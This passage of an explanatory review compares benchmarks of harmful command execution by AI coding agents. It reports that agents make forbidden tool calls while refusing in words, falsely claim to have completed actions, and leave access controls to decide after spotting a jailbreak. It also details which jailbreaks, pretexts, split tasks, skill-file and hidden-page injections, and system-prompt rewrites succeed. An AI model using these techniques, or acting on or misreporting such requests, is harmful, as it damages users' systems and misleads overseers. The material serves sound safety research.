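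Agents in RedCode-Exec refused to carry out operations on the operating system and its files more often than they refused to run buggy code, such as a program that handles unexpected input badly. They most often refused to change a start-up file so that a familiar command would do damage later. These results are mildly reassuring for system commands. The low refusal rate for buggy code is harder to interpret, because people often run imperfect programs and an agent that refused to would be a nuisance.

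Some refusals seem to have depended on individual words in the request. In one scenario, researchers asked agents to fetch pages from web addresses containing words like "dangerous". When the researchers replaced those words with random characters and kept the pages the same, one agent's refusal rate fell from 23% to 0.8%. Its success rate rose by only about seven percentage points, so most of the former refusals became failed attempts. The agent used a small model from 2024, and a newer one may rely less on individual words.

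Guo and colleagues identified refusals partly by searching for stock phrases such as apologies, and they also counted commands blocked by the framework as refusals. OpenCodeInterpreter looked safer than the other frameworks, but some of its refusals came from its fixed restrictions on certain commands and would have occurred even if the model had tried to run them.

### Persuasion

An attacker using persuasion leaves the request unchanged and adds reasons to comply. The attacker might tell a chatbot that an answer would be valuable or kind, but has to give an agent reasons to run something. In RedCode's persuasive introduction, the code is warmly recommended as a learning experience. Adding this introduction raised the GPT-3.5 agent's refusal rate from 19.1% to 33.6% and cut the success rate by almost 15 percentage points. Some other agents also refused more often with the introduction.

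Guo and colleagues conclude that these agents were more cautious about requests that look like attempts to get round safety training. That is plausible, because ordinary users seldom explain at length why a command is worth running. But the introduction also turns an instruction into a conversation between teacher and pupil. This might lead a model to apologise that it can't run code for people, which the scripts would also count as a refusal. The researchers tested only one introduction, so the result does not cover persuasion in general.

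The researchers also used short jailbreaks themselves when they asked GPT-4 and Mistral-Large to write more test cases. They began the requests with phrases such as a claim of educational purpose, because the models might otherwise have refused. They did not measure how much the phrases helped.

### How the strategies compare

Feng and colleagues compare most of these strategies in a benchmark of 2,653 cases, each of which combines one of ten kinds of harm with one of ten attack strategies. The harms are running arbitrary commands, stealing data, planting lasting access, tampering with software that others will install, destruction, scouting the internal network, gaining higher privileges, exhausting resources, extracting hidden prompts, and breaking legal or company rules.

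One of the ten strategies is to state the harmful goal directly. Seven others are a persona, the four technical pretexts, splitting and encoding. The last two hide the harmful part in scripts that run when someone builds or installs software, or in documents that the agent reads while doing the task.

The researchers tested eight mostly open models in three frameworks: Claude Code, OpenClaw and IFlow, which manages multi-step workflows. None of the models came from Anthropic, so the Claude Code results don't show how Anthropic's Claude models would perform. The percentages for nearly all the models are consistent with a subset of exactly 1,000 cases, roughly 100 per strategy, rather than the full 2,653.

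The paper's appendix gives each strategy's success rate in 22 combinations of model and framework. The numbers below are simple averages of those rates and comparisons with the direct requests.

| Strategy | Average success rate | Combinations above direct | Combinations below direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting into steps | 70.3% | 15 | 6 |
| Direct request | 66.6% | – | – |
| Claimed security audit | 66.6% | 9 | 13 |
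| Persona | 63.0% | 7 | 14 |
| Invented fault | 61.4% | 6 | 16 |
| Encoding | 59.4% | 1 | 20 |

The persona succeeded in 83% to 88% of cases in IFlow, depending on the model, and in 26% to 78% in OpenClaw. In Claude Code it succeeded in 20% to 76%, excluding Qwen3-32B, which scored close to zero on everything there. Stating the goal openly usually worked at least as well. The persona's largest gain over direct requests, from 59.8% to 70.0% for Qwen2.5-Coder in OpenClaw, could be chance, since each rate comes from only about 100 cases. The largest drops are probably not due to chance. With the persona, the success rate fell from 62.9% to 42.0% for Kimi-K2.5 in OpenClaw and from 92.8% to 76.0% for GLM-4.6 in Claude Code.

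This comparison doesn't show that a persona makes agents safer, because the persona cases and the direct cases are different tasks, and one group may be harder. The direct cases are also a poor baseline. Some mix languages or use an unusual style, and Feng and colleagues explain that overly explicit combinations of harm and strategy had fewer cases in the end. The direct requests that remained may be ones that agents were likely to accept. Measuring a jailbreak's effect requires running the same task with and without it, as in the experiments with the 2024 template and the persuasive introduction.

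Giving each case a single strategy also leaves out combinations. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* starts from the hypothesis that attacks a model resists individually can succeed together, because the combination is further from anything in its safety training. For example, an attacker could combine a persona with an invented fault by posing as an engineer with a broken server.

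### What counted as success

A language model, Gemini-3-Flash, judged whether each run was harmful from its record. Under its instructions, creating a dangerous script or accessing sensitive files was a sign of harm, and a run counted as harmful even if the agent reported an error at the end, as long as a dangerous action came first. The absence of a refusal was not enough to count as success. The resulting rates measure something between issuing a harmful command and changing the system. Unlike in RedCode, no script checked the state of the machine.

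The judge was also given the intended harm and the attack strategy before it read the record, which might have biased it toward finding them. Feng and colleagues do not report how often people agreed with its verdicts. The human checks in LITMUS suggest that language models can judge such records well, but LITMUS used a different judge with different instructions.

The selection of cases also raises doubts about the success rates. The researchers generated more than 8,000 candidates, ran them with Qwen3-Coder in Claude Code and OpenClaw, and discarded those that were incoherent or did not run. Language models and then people reviewed the rest. The 73.63% success rate highlighted in the paper's abstract comes from Qwen3-Coder in Claude Code, a combination that had also been used to filter the cases. Kimi-K2.5 and GLM-4.6, which were not used in the selection, scored even higher in Claude Code,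 so the filtering can't fully explain the high rate. It may still have raised all the models' rates by favouring tasks that an agent can easily carry out.

### The same model in different frameworks

The framework often affected the result far more than the strategy did. Kimi-K2 carried out 24.6% of the harmful tasks in Claude Code, 71.1% in OpenClaw and 90.0% in IFlow. The table lists the overall rate, then the rates for destructive actions and resource exhaustion, rounded to whole percentages.

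| Model | Claude Code: overall / destructive / exhaustion | OpenClaw: overall / destructive / exhaustion | IFlow: overall / destructive / exhaustion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2 | 25 / 23 / 21 | 71 / 68 / 65 | 90 / 91 / 97 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 78 / 82 / 88 | 50 / 49 / 52 | 84 / 84 / 93 |
| GLM-4.6 | 83 / 81 / 87 | 71 / 65 / 81 | 89 / 88 / 95 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 20 / 15 / 17 | 24 / 25 / 36 | 81 / 79 / 86 |
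| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 58 / 53 / 62 | 64 / 62 / 71 | 75 / 76 / 78 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 66 / 57 / 66 | 63 / 61 / 58 | 82 / 82 / 88 |
| Qwen3-32B | – | 59 / 63 / 41 | 82 / 81 / 84 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 74 / 68 / 84 | – | – |

Feng and colleagues write that attack success rates were consistently higher in OpenClaw and IFlow than in Claude Code, but their figures support this only for IFlow. Six models have overall results in both Claude Code and OpenClaw. GLM-4.6 (82.9%, against 70.8% in OpenClaw), Kimi-K2.5 and Qwen3-VL-235B had higher rates in Claude Code, and the other three had higher rates in OpenClaw.

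AgentHazard attributes the differences between frameworks to their system prompts, tool handling and permission limits. It added no safety instructions, so these were the frameworks' defaults. But a low rate can also mean that a model works badly with a framework. Qwen3-32B scored between 0% and 2% on every strategy in Claude Code, including direct requests, although it carried out 82.4% of the tasks in IFlow. A change that large looks more like a technical mismatch than caution. AgentHazard has no harmless tasks to show whether a model can do anything useful in a given framework, so Kimi-K2's 24.6% could partly reflect the same problem. AgentHarm includes harmless versions of its tasks to rule this out.

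Resource exhaustion had a higher success rate than destruction in 17 of the 21 combinations. Feng and colleagues suggest this is because it involves routine-looking actions that don't trigger a refusal. In He and colleagues' 2024 experiment, however, attacks on availability were the least successful kind. The two results may not conflict, because He and colleagues counted commands that worked, whereas the judge in the newer study could count an attempt to overload a machine even if the machine withstood it. The newer category is also broader, since it includes running up costs and using up a quota on an outside service.

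### How harm builds up, and what guard models catch

Feng and colleagues also had the judge assess the runs after each step, using Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. In OpenClaw, the share of harmful runs rose from 29.9% after the first step to 68.1% after the third. In IFlow it rose from 23.5% to 67.6%, and in Claude Code from 33.5% to 45.0%. The researchers conclude that a single-turn test would miss most of the harm. This is wrong for Claude Code on their own numbers, since the rate after one step was already more than three quarters of the final 43.0%.

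Those final rates are puzzling. A harmful action stays on the record as the run continues, so the rate should never fall, but in IFlow it dropped from 72.1% after four steps to 64.2% at the end. The four-step rate may cover only longer cases. The researchers note that in the test of guard models it covers only the 1,296 cases with at least four steps, but they do not say whether this also applies to the agents. Even if it does, it would not explain why the rates after three steps are higher than the final ones in all three frameworks.

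The final rates for Claude Code and IFlow also differ from the main results for the same model (57.8% and 74.7%). Harm seems to accumulate over several steps, but the exact figure for the increase is not reliable.

The guard models read only the task descriptions, not the agents' actions. None flagged more than 4.11% of the cases when shown only the first step. When shown the full description, Llama-Guard-3-8B flagged the most, at 27.03%, while three versions of Qwen3Guard flagged between 15% and 17%. The largest version of Qwen3Guard did no better than the smallest, so Feng and colleagues suspect that training examples matter more than model size.

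A filter that reads requests before the agent acts would have caught at most 27% of these cases. Guard models that also check the agent's commands might do better, since the harm in a split task may be visible only in the commands, but the researchers did not test this. They also tested only harmful tasks, so the false alarm rate is unknown. An operator would need that rate to judge whether the filter is usable on ordinary maintenance requests.

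## What happens when the system prompt is manipulated?

The jailbreaks described so far reach the model through the user's messages or through files the agent opens. The system prompt takes priority over both because developers train models to follow it over anything a user types. An attacker who can write the system prompt can give harmful instructions that same priority.

In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI argued for this ranking. They compared a language model to an operating system that runs every instruction with full privileges, whoever supplied it. Real operating systems give programs different levels of access, and the researchers proposed doing the same for instructions. System messages come first, then user messages, then tool outputs. A customer can ask a car-sales chatbot to speak Spanish, which is compatible with the developer's instructions,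 but can't order it to sell a car for a dollar. The researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to respond to such conflicts as if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction. Its robustness to jailbreaks rose by more than 30%, although the training data included no jailbreaks. It also refused some harmless requests.

OpenAI later added a level. The system message now belongs to the provider, and the developer message below it belongs to whoever builds the application. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, also from OpenAI, write the rule as a formula. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses, and let C₁ to C₄ be the sets of responses that the system, developer, user and tool instructions allow. Then, going down the list:

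Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if that set is not empty, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

Each level narrows the model's choice of responses, but the model ignores instructions that it cannot reconcile with the levels above. If the system message on a company server puts the payroll folder off limits and a user asks the agent to delete it, no response satisfies both, so the agent ignores the user's request.

The formula does not mention harm. If the system message instead tells the agent to carry out every maintenance request without question, the request to delete the folder does not conflict with it, and a model that applied the ranking perfectly would delete the folder. Only the model's separate training to refuse could prevent this. Wallace and colleagues explicitly assume that only the application developer can provide the system message, and the ranking's protection against hostile users depends on that assumption.

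### Who can write the instructions

An operator, the company or person who builds an application on a provider's model, normally writes the system prompt. A malicious operator therefore needs only an account to give the agent harmful instructions. The likely victims are the application's users, whose files and passwords the agent handles, or outside systems it can reach.

A provider can respond by ranking its own rules above the operator's. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five levels: the platform's rules, the developer's system prompt, settings for each user, the user's message, and data or tool output. This only helps if the model follows the platform's rules over the developer's. When Guo and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-5-Mini to respect the ranking, its score on conflicts between system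 and user rose from 0.84 to 0.95. Its score stayed at 0.86 on conflicts between system and developer, which are the relevant ones when the operator is malicious.

The owner of an agent on a personal computer can often change its instructions too, but usually gains little by doing so, as with any other jailbreak on their own machine.

The victim may also be the person running the agent. Many frameworks load project instructions from a file in the code repository, and some also load skill files. Anyone who can change these files, such as a project contributor or a skill's publisher, can give instructions to the agent of a user who asked for nothing harmful. LITMUS's attacks through skill files work this way.

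The ranking works poorly for these files. In their 2024 training data, Wallace and colleagues treated every instruction found during browsing or tool use as one to ignore, but a skill is useless if the agent ignores it. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) points out that the same email can be an instruction or data, depending on the context. Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents security duality*, call the failure to keep the two apart "instruction boundary collapse".

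A user who imitates a system message has the least power. The framework still sends the text as part of the user's message, so the imitation works only if the model relies on how the text looks rather than where it came from. Guo and colleagues at OpenAI tested their trained model on fake system messages that give the attacker authority. They had excluded this attack from training, but the model still resisted it significantly better than it had before training.

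### Rewritten roles in 2023

*Evil Geniuses* (Tian, Yang and colleagues, 2023) is an early test of what happens when an attacker controls the role instructions. The researchers attacked three multi-agent systems, CAMEL, MetaGPT and ChatDev, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. ChatDev imitates a software company, with agents as its executives, programmers and reviewers. When the researchers rewrote the description of the whole company, its agents failed to refuse 97% of harmful requests and gave a fully harmful answer to 43%. When they rewrote the roles of individual agents instead, the figures were 93% and 28%. Attacks on the chief executive alone prevented a refusal in 75% of cases, compared with 7% for the programmer and none for the reviewer.

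Tian and colleagues attribute this to the senior agents' authority over the others. The order of work may matter just as much, since ChatDev's reviewer comes in late. The study's main results include no success rate for the original roles, so readers can't tell how much rewriting them added. The researchers counted harmful answers, including programs and documents, rather than commands that damaged a machine.

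### The GAP benchmark

In *Mind the GAP* (2026), Cartagena and Teixeira measured how much the wording of the system prompt affects newer models. In February 2026, they tested six models (listed in the table below) in six settings: pharmaceuticals, finance, education, employment, law and DevOps (running software infrastructure). Each setting has four or five simulated tools that return invented sensitive data.

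Each setting has seven harmful scenarios. One is a plain request for restricted data. In the others, the attacker gives the model an "evil confidant" persona, claims high authority, invents an emergency, tells the model it now has administrator access, recasts it as an unrestricted data analyst, or hides the extraction inside a harmless-looking report. Some versions of a request specify which tool to use, while others give only the goal.

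Every scenario ran with three system prompts. The neutral prompt gave the model a job and told it to use its tools to help. The protective prompt added instructions to check that an action is authorised before calling a tool, to leave personal data alone without explicit permission, and to explain a refusal instead of going ahead. The tool-encouraging prompt told the model to call the relevant tools first and use all of them. With repetitions, this gave 13,533 usable harmful runs. Each tool call was checked against fixed rules, and an attempt counted even if a safeguard then blocked it.

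The table gives the percentage of harmful runs in which the model attempted at least one forbidden call.

| Model | All settings: neutral / protective / tool-encouraging | DevOps only: neutral / protective / tool-encouraging |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 / 5 / 26 | 51 / 25 / 48 |
| GPT-5.2 | 69 / 27 / 84 | 62 / 22 / 97 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 67 / 43 / 76 | 83 / 65 / 88 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 79 / 62 / 50 | 95 / 87 / 63 |
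| Kimi K2.5 | 70 / 36 / 75 | 93 / 71 / 99 |
| GLM-4.7 | 77 / 40 / 85 | 89 / 52 / 94 |

The gap between a model's best and worst prompt ranged from 21 percentage points for Claude to 57 for GPT-5.2. Of the 18 pairwise differences between prompts, 16 remained statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

Unlike the other models, DeepSeek became safer when the system prompt encouraged it to use tools. It averaged 3.4 tool calls per run with the neutral prompt but 1.8 with the encouraging one, and it made none in 35% of the encouraged runs. Cartagena and Teixeira could not explain why.

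Most of the protective paragraph's effect also comes from models calling no tools. GPT-5.2 called no tool in 22% of neutral runs and 67% of protected ones. Among runs in which it did use a tool, the share with a forbidden call fell only slightly, from 89% to 85%. The researchers conclude that once models start using tools, their safety reasoning is about equally limited. That conclusion is a little harsh, because a model that recognises a harmful request should usually call no tools, so excluding runs without tool calls leaves mainly the failures.

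A more serious gap is that the researchers did not report whether the models finished the benchmark's harmless control tasks, so the protective paragraph might also have made them less useful. Models made forbidden calls in 3.8% of the control runs, most of them DeepSeek's.

### Refusing in words, acting anyway

Even with the protective prompt, models carried out the forbidden action through tool calls but refused it in their final message in 219 runs, about 5% of the protected runs. This happened with all six models. The model made exactly one forbidden call in 167 of these runs and two in the rest. Legal scenarios accounted for 108 of the 219 runs.

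The agents sometimes made a forbidden call even while refusing. With the protective prompt, this happened in 1% of Claude's refusals and 31% of DeepSeek's. With the tool-encouraging prompt, it happened in 211 of GPT-5.2's 266 refusals (79%). An operator who only counted refusals in that last condition would have missed the forbidden calls that accompanied most of them.

Some of these cases are less serious than they sound. The researchers scored the last message, after all the tool calls had ended, so a model may have fetched a record and then declined to reveal it because of what it contained. By definition, none of the 219 final messages contained the planted personal data. A late refusal still keeps data from a user who asked to read it, but it would not prevent a deletion that had already run.

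In one DevOps run with the tool-encouraging prompt, Claude correctly identified the "evil confidant" persona as a jailbreak in its written reasoning and rejected it. It then requested four production secrets anyway, saying it could "let the access controls handle whether the user has permission". The controls blocked the requests in that run. Blocking had no detectable effect on how often models tried, although the test could have missed an effect smaller than about 10 points.

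GAP's tools are simulated functions that look up records, so it is not mainly a test of shell commands. Most of its settings have nothing to do with running a computer. DevOps, the closest setting, was one of the two worst, with an average forbidden-call rate of 79% with the neutral prompt and 54% with the protective one. Even there, the violations the paper describes involve exposing passwords and configurations. The results are therefore far more relevant to confidentiality than to deletion or resource exhaustion.

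### Skill files that steer harmless requests

*SkillSafetyBench* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that use a command line. Its 155 cases start from 47 ordinary tasks, such as repairing a software build or checking invoices, and the user never asks for anything harmful. The attack is in a skill file, usually with supporting files that make its instructions look routine. A script for each case checks what the agent produced for evidence that the attack worked.

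In one case, the user asks for answers from a company's records, and the skill file contains an instruction to attach a "recovery bundle" to the results. The bundle contains a login token and recovery codes. In another, the skill file describes certain mismatched bank details as left over from an old migration, and the agent leaves real signs of fraud out of its report.

The attacks succeeded in 15.5% of cases with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, 41.8% with GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and 50.3% with GLM-5.1 in Codex. The framework mattered for some models. The success rate against GLM-5.1 was lower in Claude Code, at 33.5%, while the rate against MiniMax-M2.7 was about 34% in both frameworks. A language model that independently judged three of these model and framework combinations agreed with the scripts in 93% to 94% of cases.

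The wording of the skill file alone was often enough to steer the agent. Jin and colleagues removed the supporting files from 60 cases and ran them again with GPT-5.4 in Codex. In the 20 cases where the attack depended on something a supporting file did, such as a program that ran in place of the real one, successes fell from an average of 11.3 to 1. In the other 40, they fell only from 15 to 14.

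These rates do not directly measure how often agents run harmful system commands. Only four cases involve destroying data, and six involve denial of service. Attacks that misled the agent about which information to trust succeeded 59% of the time on average, compared with 19% for those that tampered with how programs run. The harm also varies a lot. One case counts as a lasting foothold if the agent leaves behind a small script that runs the project's own tests. This is worrying mainly because a worse script might also have got through.

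### Is a hostile prompt stronger than a protective one?

None of these experiments ran the same tasks with a hostile, a neutral and a protective prompt, so the comparison has to be indirect.

On GAP, the protective paragraph had a larger effect than the tool-encouraging one. It lowered forbidden calls by 15 to 42 points, while the tool-encouraging one raised them by 5 to 15 points in the five models other than DeepSeek. High starting rates don't explain the difference, though they left less room for an increase. GPT-5.2's rate rose about half of the way to 100% with the tool-encouraging paragraph and fell about 60% of the way to zero with the protective one, and the other four models showed the same tendency. However, the tool-encouraging paragraph probably understates what a hostile one could do, because it is the kind of advice a well-meaning developer might write.

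SkillSafetyBench suggests the opposite. With GPT-5.4 in Codex, hostile skill files produced unsafe behaviour in 25 of 60 cases. Without them, the rate would presumably have been close to zero. When Jin and colleagues added trusted files that warned the agent about such attacks, 18 of the 60 attacks still succeeded, and the agent fully completed 15 tasks instead of 20. Even the drop from 25 to 18 is uncertain, because three runs without the trusted files gave 25, 25 and 29 successful attacks.

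How well a protective prompt works also depends on training. *IHEval* (2025) found that stating the order of priority in the prompt did not noticeably improve the performance of GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 70B. After Guo and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-5-Mini on conflicts between instructions at different priority levels, a safety policy in the system prompt worked much better, and unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%.

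An attacker who can edit the system prompt can delete the protective text. For GPT-5.2, replacing GAP's protective paragraph with the tool-encouraging one would raise the share of harmful runs with a forbidden call from 27% to 84%, and nothing in the new text would look like a jailbreak. Write access gives the attacker this advantage regardless of which paragraph has the larger effect when added to a neutral prompt. Protective wording is still worth having against users who can't change it, but with GPT-5.2 more than a quarter of harmful runs still included a forbidden call.

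## How often do recent agents carry out harmful commands?

The tools in GAP returned invented records, so an agent could attempt a forbidden call without damaging anything. To count the harmful commands that agents carry out, researchers need a machine the agent can change, a check of what changed, and a way to undo it before the next test. LITMUS, the 2026 benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, provides all three.

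### Plain requests on a real machine

LITMUS starts from 117 plain requests. Language models drafted 55 of them. Another 44 come from public records of software vulnerabilities and 18 from reports by penetration testers, who break into systems to find weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues rewrote the requests by hand, tried each on a live machine, and fixed or dropped those that didn't work. Six attack variants of each request bring the total to 819.

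The agents ran in OpenClaw on Ubuntu 24.04, a widely used version of Linux. One language model played the user and made the request. After the conversation ended, a second model inspected the machine. For example, if the request was to turn off the firewall, it checked the firewall's status. A third model used this evidence to decide whether the operation had happened, a fourth judged the agent's reply separately, and a fifth reset the machine before and after each test. Without the reset, an agent could be counted as having deleted a file that an earlier test had already removed.

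The table gives the percentage of plain requests that changed the machine as intended, averaged over three runs. The number of requests in each group is in brackets.

| Model in OpenClaw | All (117) | System settings and services (31) | Files and data (22) | Running code (23) | Sending data out (10) | Chains of tasks (31) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 71.5 | 75 | 65 | 62 | 97 | 71 |
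| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 69.8 | 78 | 71 | 58 | 83 | 65 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 58.1 | 68 | 61 | 49 | 97 | 41 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.0 | 66 | 53 | 47 | 87 | 48 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 55.8 | 52 | 50 | 54 | 83 | 57 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.6 | 47 | 46 | 40 | 70 | 22 |

With 117 requests, each overall rate could be off by about nine percentage points in either direction. The three models in the middle are therefore effectively tied, but the gap between Claude and the DeepSeek models is too large to be due to chance.

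Claude carried out far fewer chains of operations than single operations. Zhang and colleagues suggest that putting several malicious steps in one request makes the intent easier to see. That fits the AgentHazard results, where spreading the steps out was the most successful strategy.

These rates mostly concern secrets and control of the machine. Of the 117 requests, 56 are labelled as information disclosure, 42 as exfiltration (sending data out) and only six as denial of service. A request can have several labels, and some requests that threaten availability have other labels instead, such as one to stop the service that lets people log in remotely. Still, LITMUS is a poor guide to how often an agent would set off a fork bomb.

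LITMUS may also include requests that don't deserve a refusal. A server's owner may have good reasons to stop remote logins or add an access key, and an agent usually can't tell the owner from an intruder. LITMUS counts these operations as successful attacks no matter who might plausibly have asked for them. Some of the 40.6% may therefore be requests that a careful human administrator would also have carried out, though this hardly applies to mailing a login token to an unknown address.

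### The same requests in another framework

Zhang and colleagues repeated the tests in Hermes Agent, an open-source framework that has different permissions from OpenClaw and loads skills differently. They adapted the few requests that only made sense in OpenClaw and kept the rest.

| Model | OpenClaw | Hermes |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 71.5% | 75.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 69.8% | 76.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 58.1% | 34.5% |
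| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.0% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 55.8% | 76.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.6% | 46.7% |

Claude carried out harmful commands at the lowest rate in OpenClaw, while GPT-5.3-Codex had the lowest rate in Hermes. Caution may not explain all of GPT-5.3-Codex's improvement. It reported actions that had not happened in 6% of cases in OpenClaw and 16% in Hermes, so some attacks failed because the model tried to carry them out and made a mistake, or only claimed to have carried them out.

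The results from Hermes, the second framework, also weaken Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that requests to send data out are a universal weakness. Every model complied most often with these requests in OpenClaw. In Hermes, however, Claude carried out 47% of them and GPT-5.3-Codex 23%, and both models complied more often with requests involving system settings and services. The ranking was never very reliable, because the group contains only ten requests.

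### When the reply and the machine disagree

One model judges the agent's reply and another judges the state of the machine, so each test falls into one of four categories. The results below are for plain requests in OpenClaw and cover the models with the lowest and highest success rates.

| | The system changed | The system did not change |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent confirmed that it had done the task** | Claude 37.5%, DeepSeek-V3.2 66.7% | Claude 4.9%, DeepSeek-V3.2 4.8% |
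| **The agent did not confirm it** | Claude 3.2%, DeepSeek-V3.2 4.8% | Claude 54.5%, DeepSeek-V3.2 23.6% |

The left column adds up to the attack success rate. Its lower cell is the most troubling. Zhang and colleagues report that in 2.87% to 4.84% of cases, depending on the model, the agent said it refused an operation it had already carried out.

Some of these cases are not outright refusals. The benchmark's conversation judge marks a reply as compliant only if the agent both agrees to the request and confirms that it has finished. An agent that replies "I'll start on that now" and then runs the command would be counted with agents that refuse but run it anyway.

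The number of cases is also small compared with the judges' errors. The human check covered 351 cases, which made up one complete OpenClaw run for each of three models. Zhang and colleagues had two students of computer science or security label each case independently, and settled disagreements themselves. The automated judges agreed closely with the final labels. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.96 for the state of the machine and 0.92 for the replies.

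The judges got 7 machine states and 14 replies wrong in 351 cases. At the published rates, about 14 of those cases would be covert operations, so the errors make their true share uncertain. The overall success rates are much more reliable, since seven wrong machine states could change them by at most two percentage points.

The students also found that inspection commands failed in 1.4% of cases and resets in 2.8%. A failed reset could affect a later test, but the reset failure rate is also small compared with the gaps between models. The success rates exclude cases that the judges could not decide after three retries, which made up at most 1.1% of any model's cases.

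In Hermes, the troubling kind of mismatch between words and actions falls to between 0.6% and 2.9%, but every model falsely claims success more often than in OpenClaw. Most mismatches in Hermes are therefore agents claiming to have done more than they did.

### Pretexts, skill files and hidden instructions

Each of the six variants disguises all 117 requests in a different way. Two present the request in the user's message as part of either an authorised red-team exercise, in which security staff play the attacker, or a debugging session. Two add a malicious skill file containing a claim that the agent is in a test environment or that it has greater privileges. The last two move the request into a text file or a web page that the agent has to open.

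Zhang and colleagues tested these on DeepSeek-V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The percentages below are for Hermes.

| Request | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 75.5 | 46.7 |
| Red-team exercise | 84.1 | 0.6 |
| Debugging session | 79.5 | 1.7 |
| Skill file, greater privileges | 82.1 | 64.1 |
| Skill file, test environment | 83.5 | 64.7 |
| Request hidden in a file | 80.3 | 36.5 |
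| Request hidden in a web page | 83.2 | 30.8 |

The red-team pretext cut Claude's harmful actions from 164 in 351 runs to two. In OpenClaw, it also pushed Claude's rate below its rate for plain requests. DeepSeek's rate rose moderately in both frameworks. Zhang and colleagues conclude that Claude treats such framing as a warning, while DeepSeek treats it as real permission.

But such claims did not always make Claude more cautious. A false story about a safety test raised its rate of carrying out harmful commands by 18 percentage points when it appeared in a skill file, while a similar story in the user's message brought the rate close to zero. The two stories were worded differently, so the comparison is not clean, but the claim's location seems to have mattered more than its content. Skill files are where an agent would normally find instructions about its surroundings.

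Skill files raised both models' rates above those for plain requests in both frameworks, though for DeepSeek in Hermes the red-team pretext worked slightly better. Hiding the request in a file or web page raised Claude's rate only slightly in OpenClaw and lowered it in Hermes, by 10 and 16 points. These results don't fully support the conclusion in the paper's main text that malicious content in skill files, documents and web pages consistently works best. The researchers acknowledge in an appendix that the effect depends on how a framework presents outside content to the model.

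### Requests that name a technique

Luo and colleagues varied how much the attacker knows. Their benchmark, AdvCLI, has 40 direct requests that state a malicious goal, 74 that also describe a technique for reaching it, and the 26 multi-stage chains mentioned earlier. They drew the goals and techniques from ATT&CK, the MITRE Corporation's public catalogue of attackers' methods. Three experts reproduced each task before including it, so an agent's failure is unlikely to mean that the task was impossible.

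The agents worked on a small mock company network with a workstation, an administration server and a web server, each in its own container. For each kind of request, the table gives the percentage of requests in which the agent called at least one tool and the percentage in which fixed checks confirmed the intended effect.

| Model and framework | Direct | With technique | Chain |
|---|---|---|---|
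| DeepSeek V4 Pro, OpenClaw | 80 / 50 | 85 / 62 | 88 / 58 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, ReAct | 50 / 35 | 70 / 51 | 15 / 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, Cursor CLI | 28 / 15 | 86 / 62 | 54 / 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, Cursor IDE | 33 / 23 | 57 / 39 | 31 / 27 |
| GPT-5.4, OpenAI Agent SDK | 30 / 15 | 49 / 31 | 15 / 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Code | 33 / 18 | 47 / 22 | 23 / 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Code | 8 / 8 | 53 / 24 | 35 / 31 |
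| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini CLI | 15 / 5 | 57 / 39 | 8 / 4 |

(ReAct is a simple loop that alternates written reasoning with tool calls. Cursor is a commercial programming tool, which comes both as an editor and as a command-line program.)

Describing a technique in the request made the agents more likely to act and to succeed. Across all 14 combinations tested, agents made tool calls for 44% of direct requests and 72% of requests that described a technique, while confirmed effects rose from 24% to 46%. Luo and colleagues explain that a technique gives the agent a plan, and that many of the individual steps look like ordinary administration or debugging. A request to take over an account sounds criminal, but administrators routinely look for programs with overly broad permissions.

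Many LITMUS requests already name one concrete operation, so the agent has little left to work out. This may partly explain why the rates in LITMUS are higher than those for direct requests here.

The two benchmarks also differ in which kinds of harm agents carry out most readily. In AdvCLI, agents were most successful at obtaining credentials, with a 57% success rate, while exfiltration succeeded in 30% of tasks. Luo and colleagues think exfiltration may prompt more refusals or go wrong more often. In LITMUS's OpenClaw tests, however, exfiltration was the easiest kind of harm to obtain. Neither result supports a general ranking of which harmful commands agents are most likely to run.

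### One sentence and a second try

Luo and colleagues also tested a pretext, which had the opposite effect on Claude. They added one sentence presenting the task as a capture-the-flag exercise, a security competition in which participants break into systems built for the purpose. For Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, the share of requests with a technique that had confirmed effects rose from 22% to 50%, and the share that led to tool calls rose from 47% to 80%.

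In LITMUS, by contrast, a red-team story cut the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out harmful commands to nearly zero. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because the model, framework and tasks all differ. Length may be part of the explanation. The LITMUS template announces at length that the work is authorised and isolated, which could resemble the jailbreaks that Anthropic trains its models to refuse, while a security student might really write a single casual sentence about a competition. No experiment has tested this by giving both pretexts to the same model.

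The competition story raised the rate of confirmed effects on requests with a technique by an average of 11 percentage points across eight combinations of model and framework, but lowered it by seven points for GPT-4o in OpenClaw. In ReAct, GPT-4o attempted 16 of the 26 chains without the story and three with it. An operator therefore can't predict from one model how another will respond to the same story.

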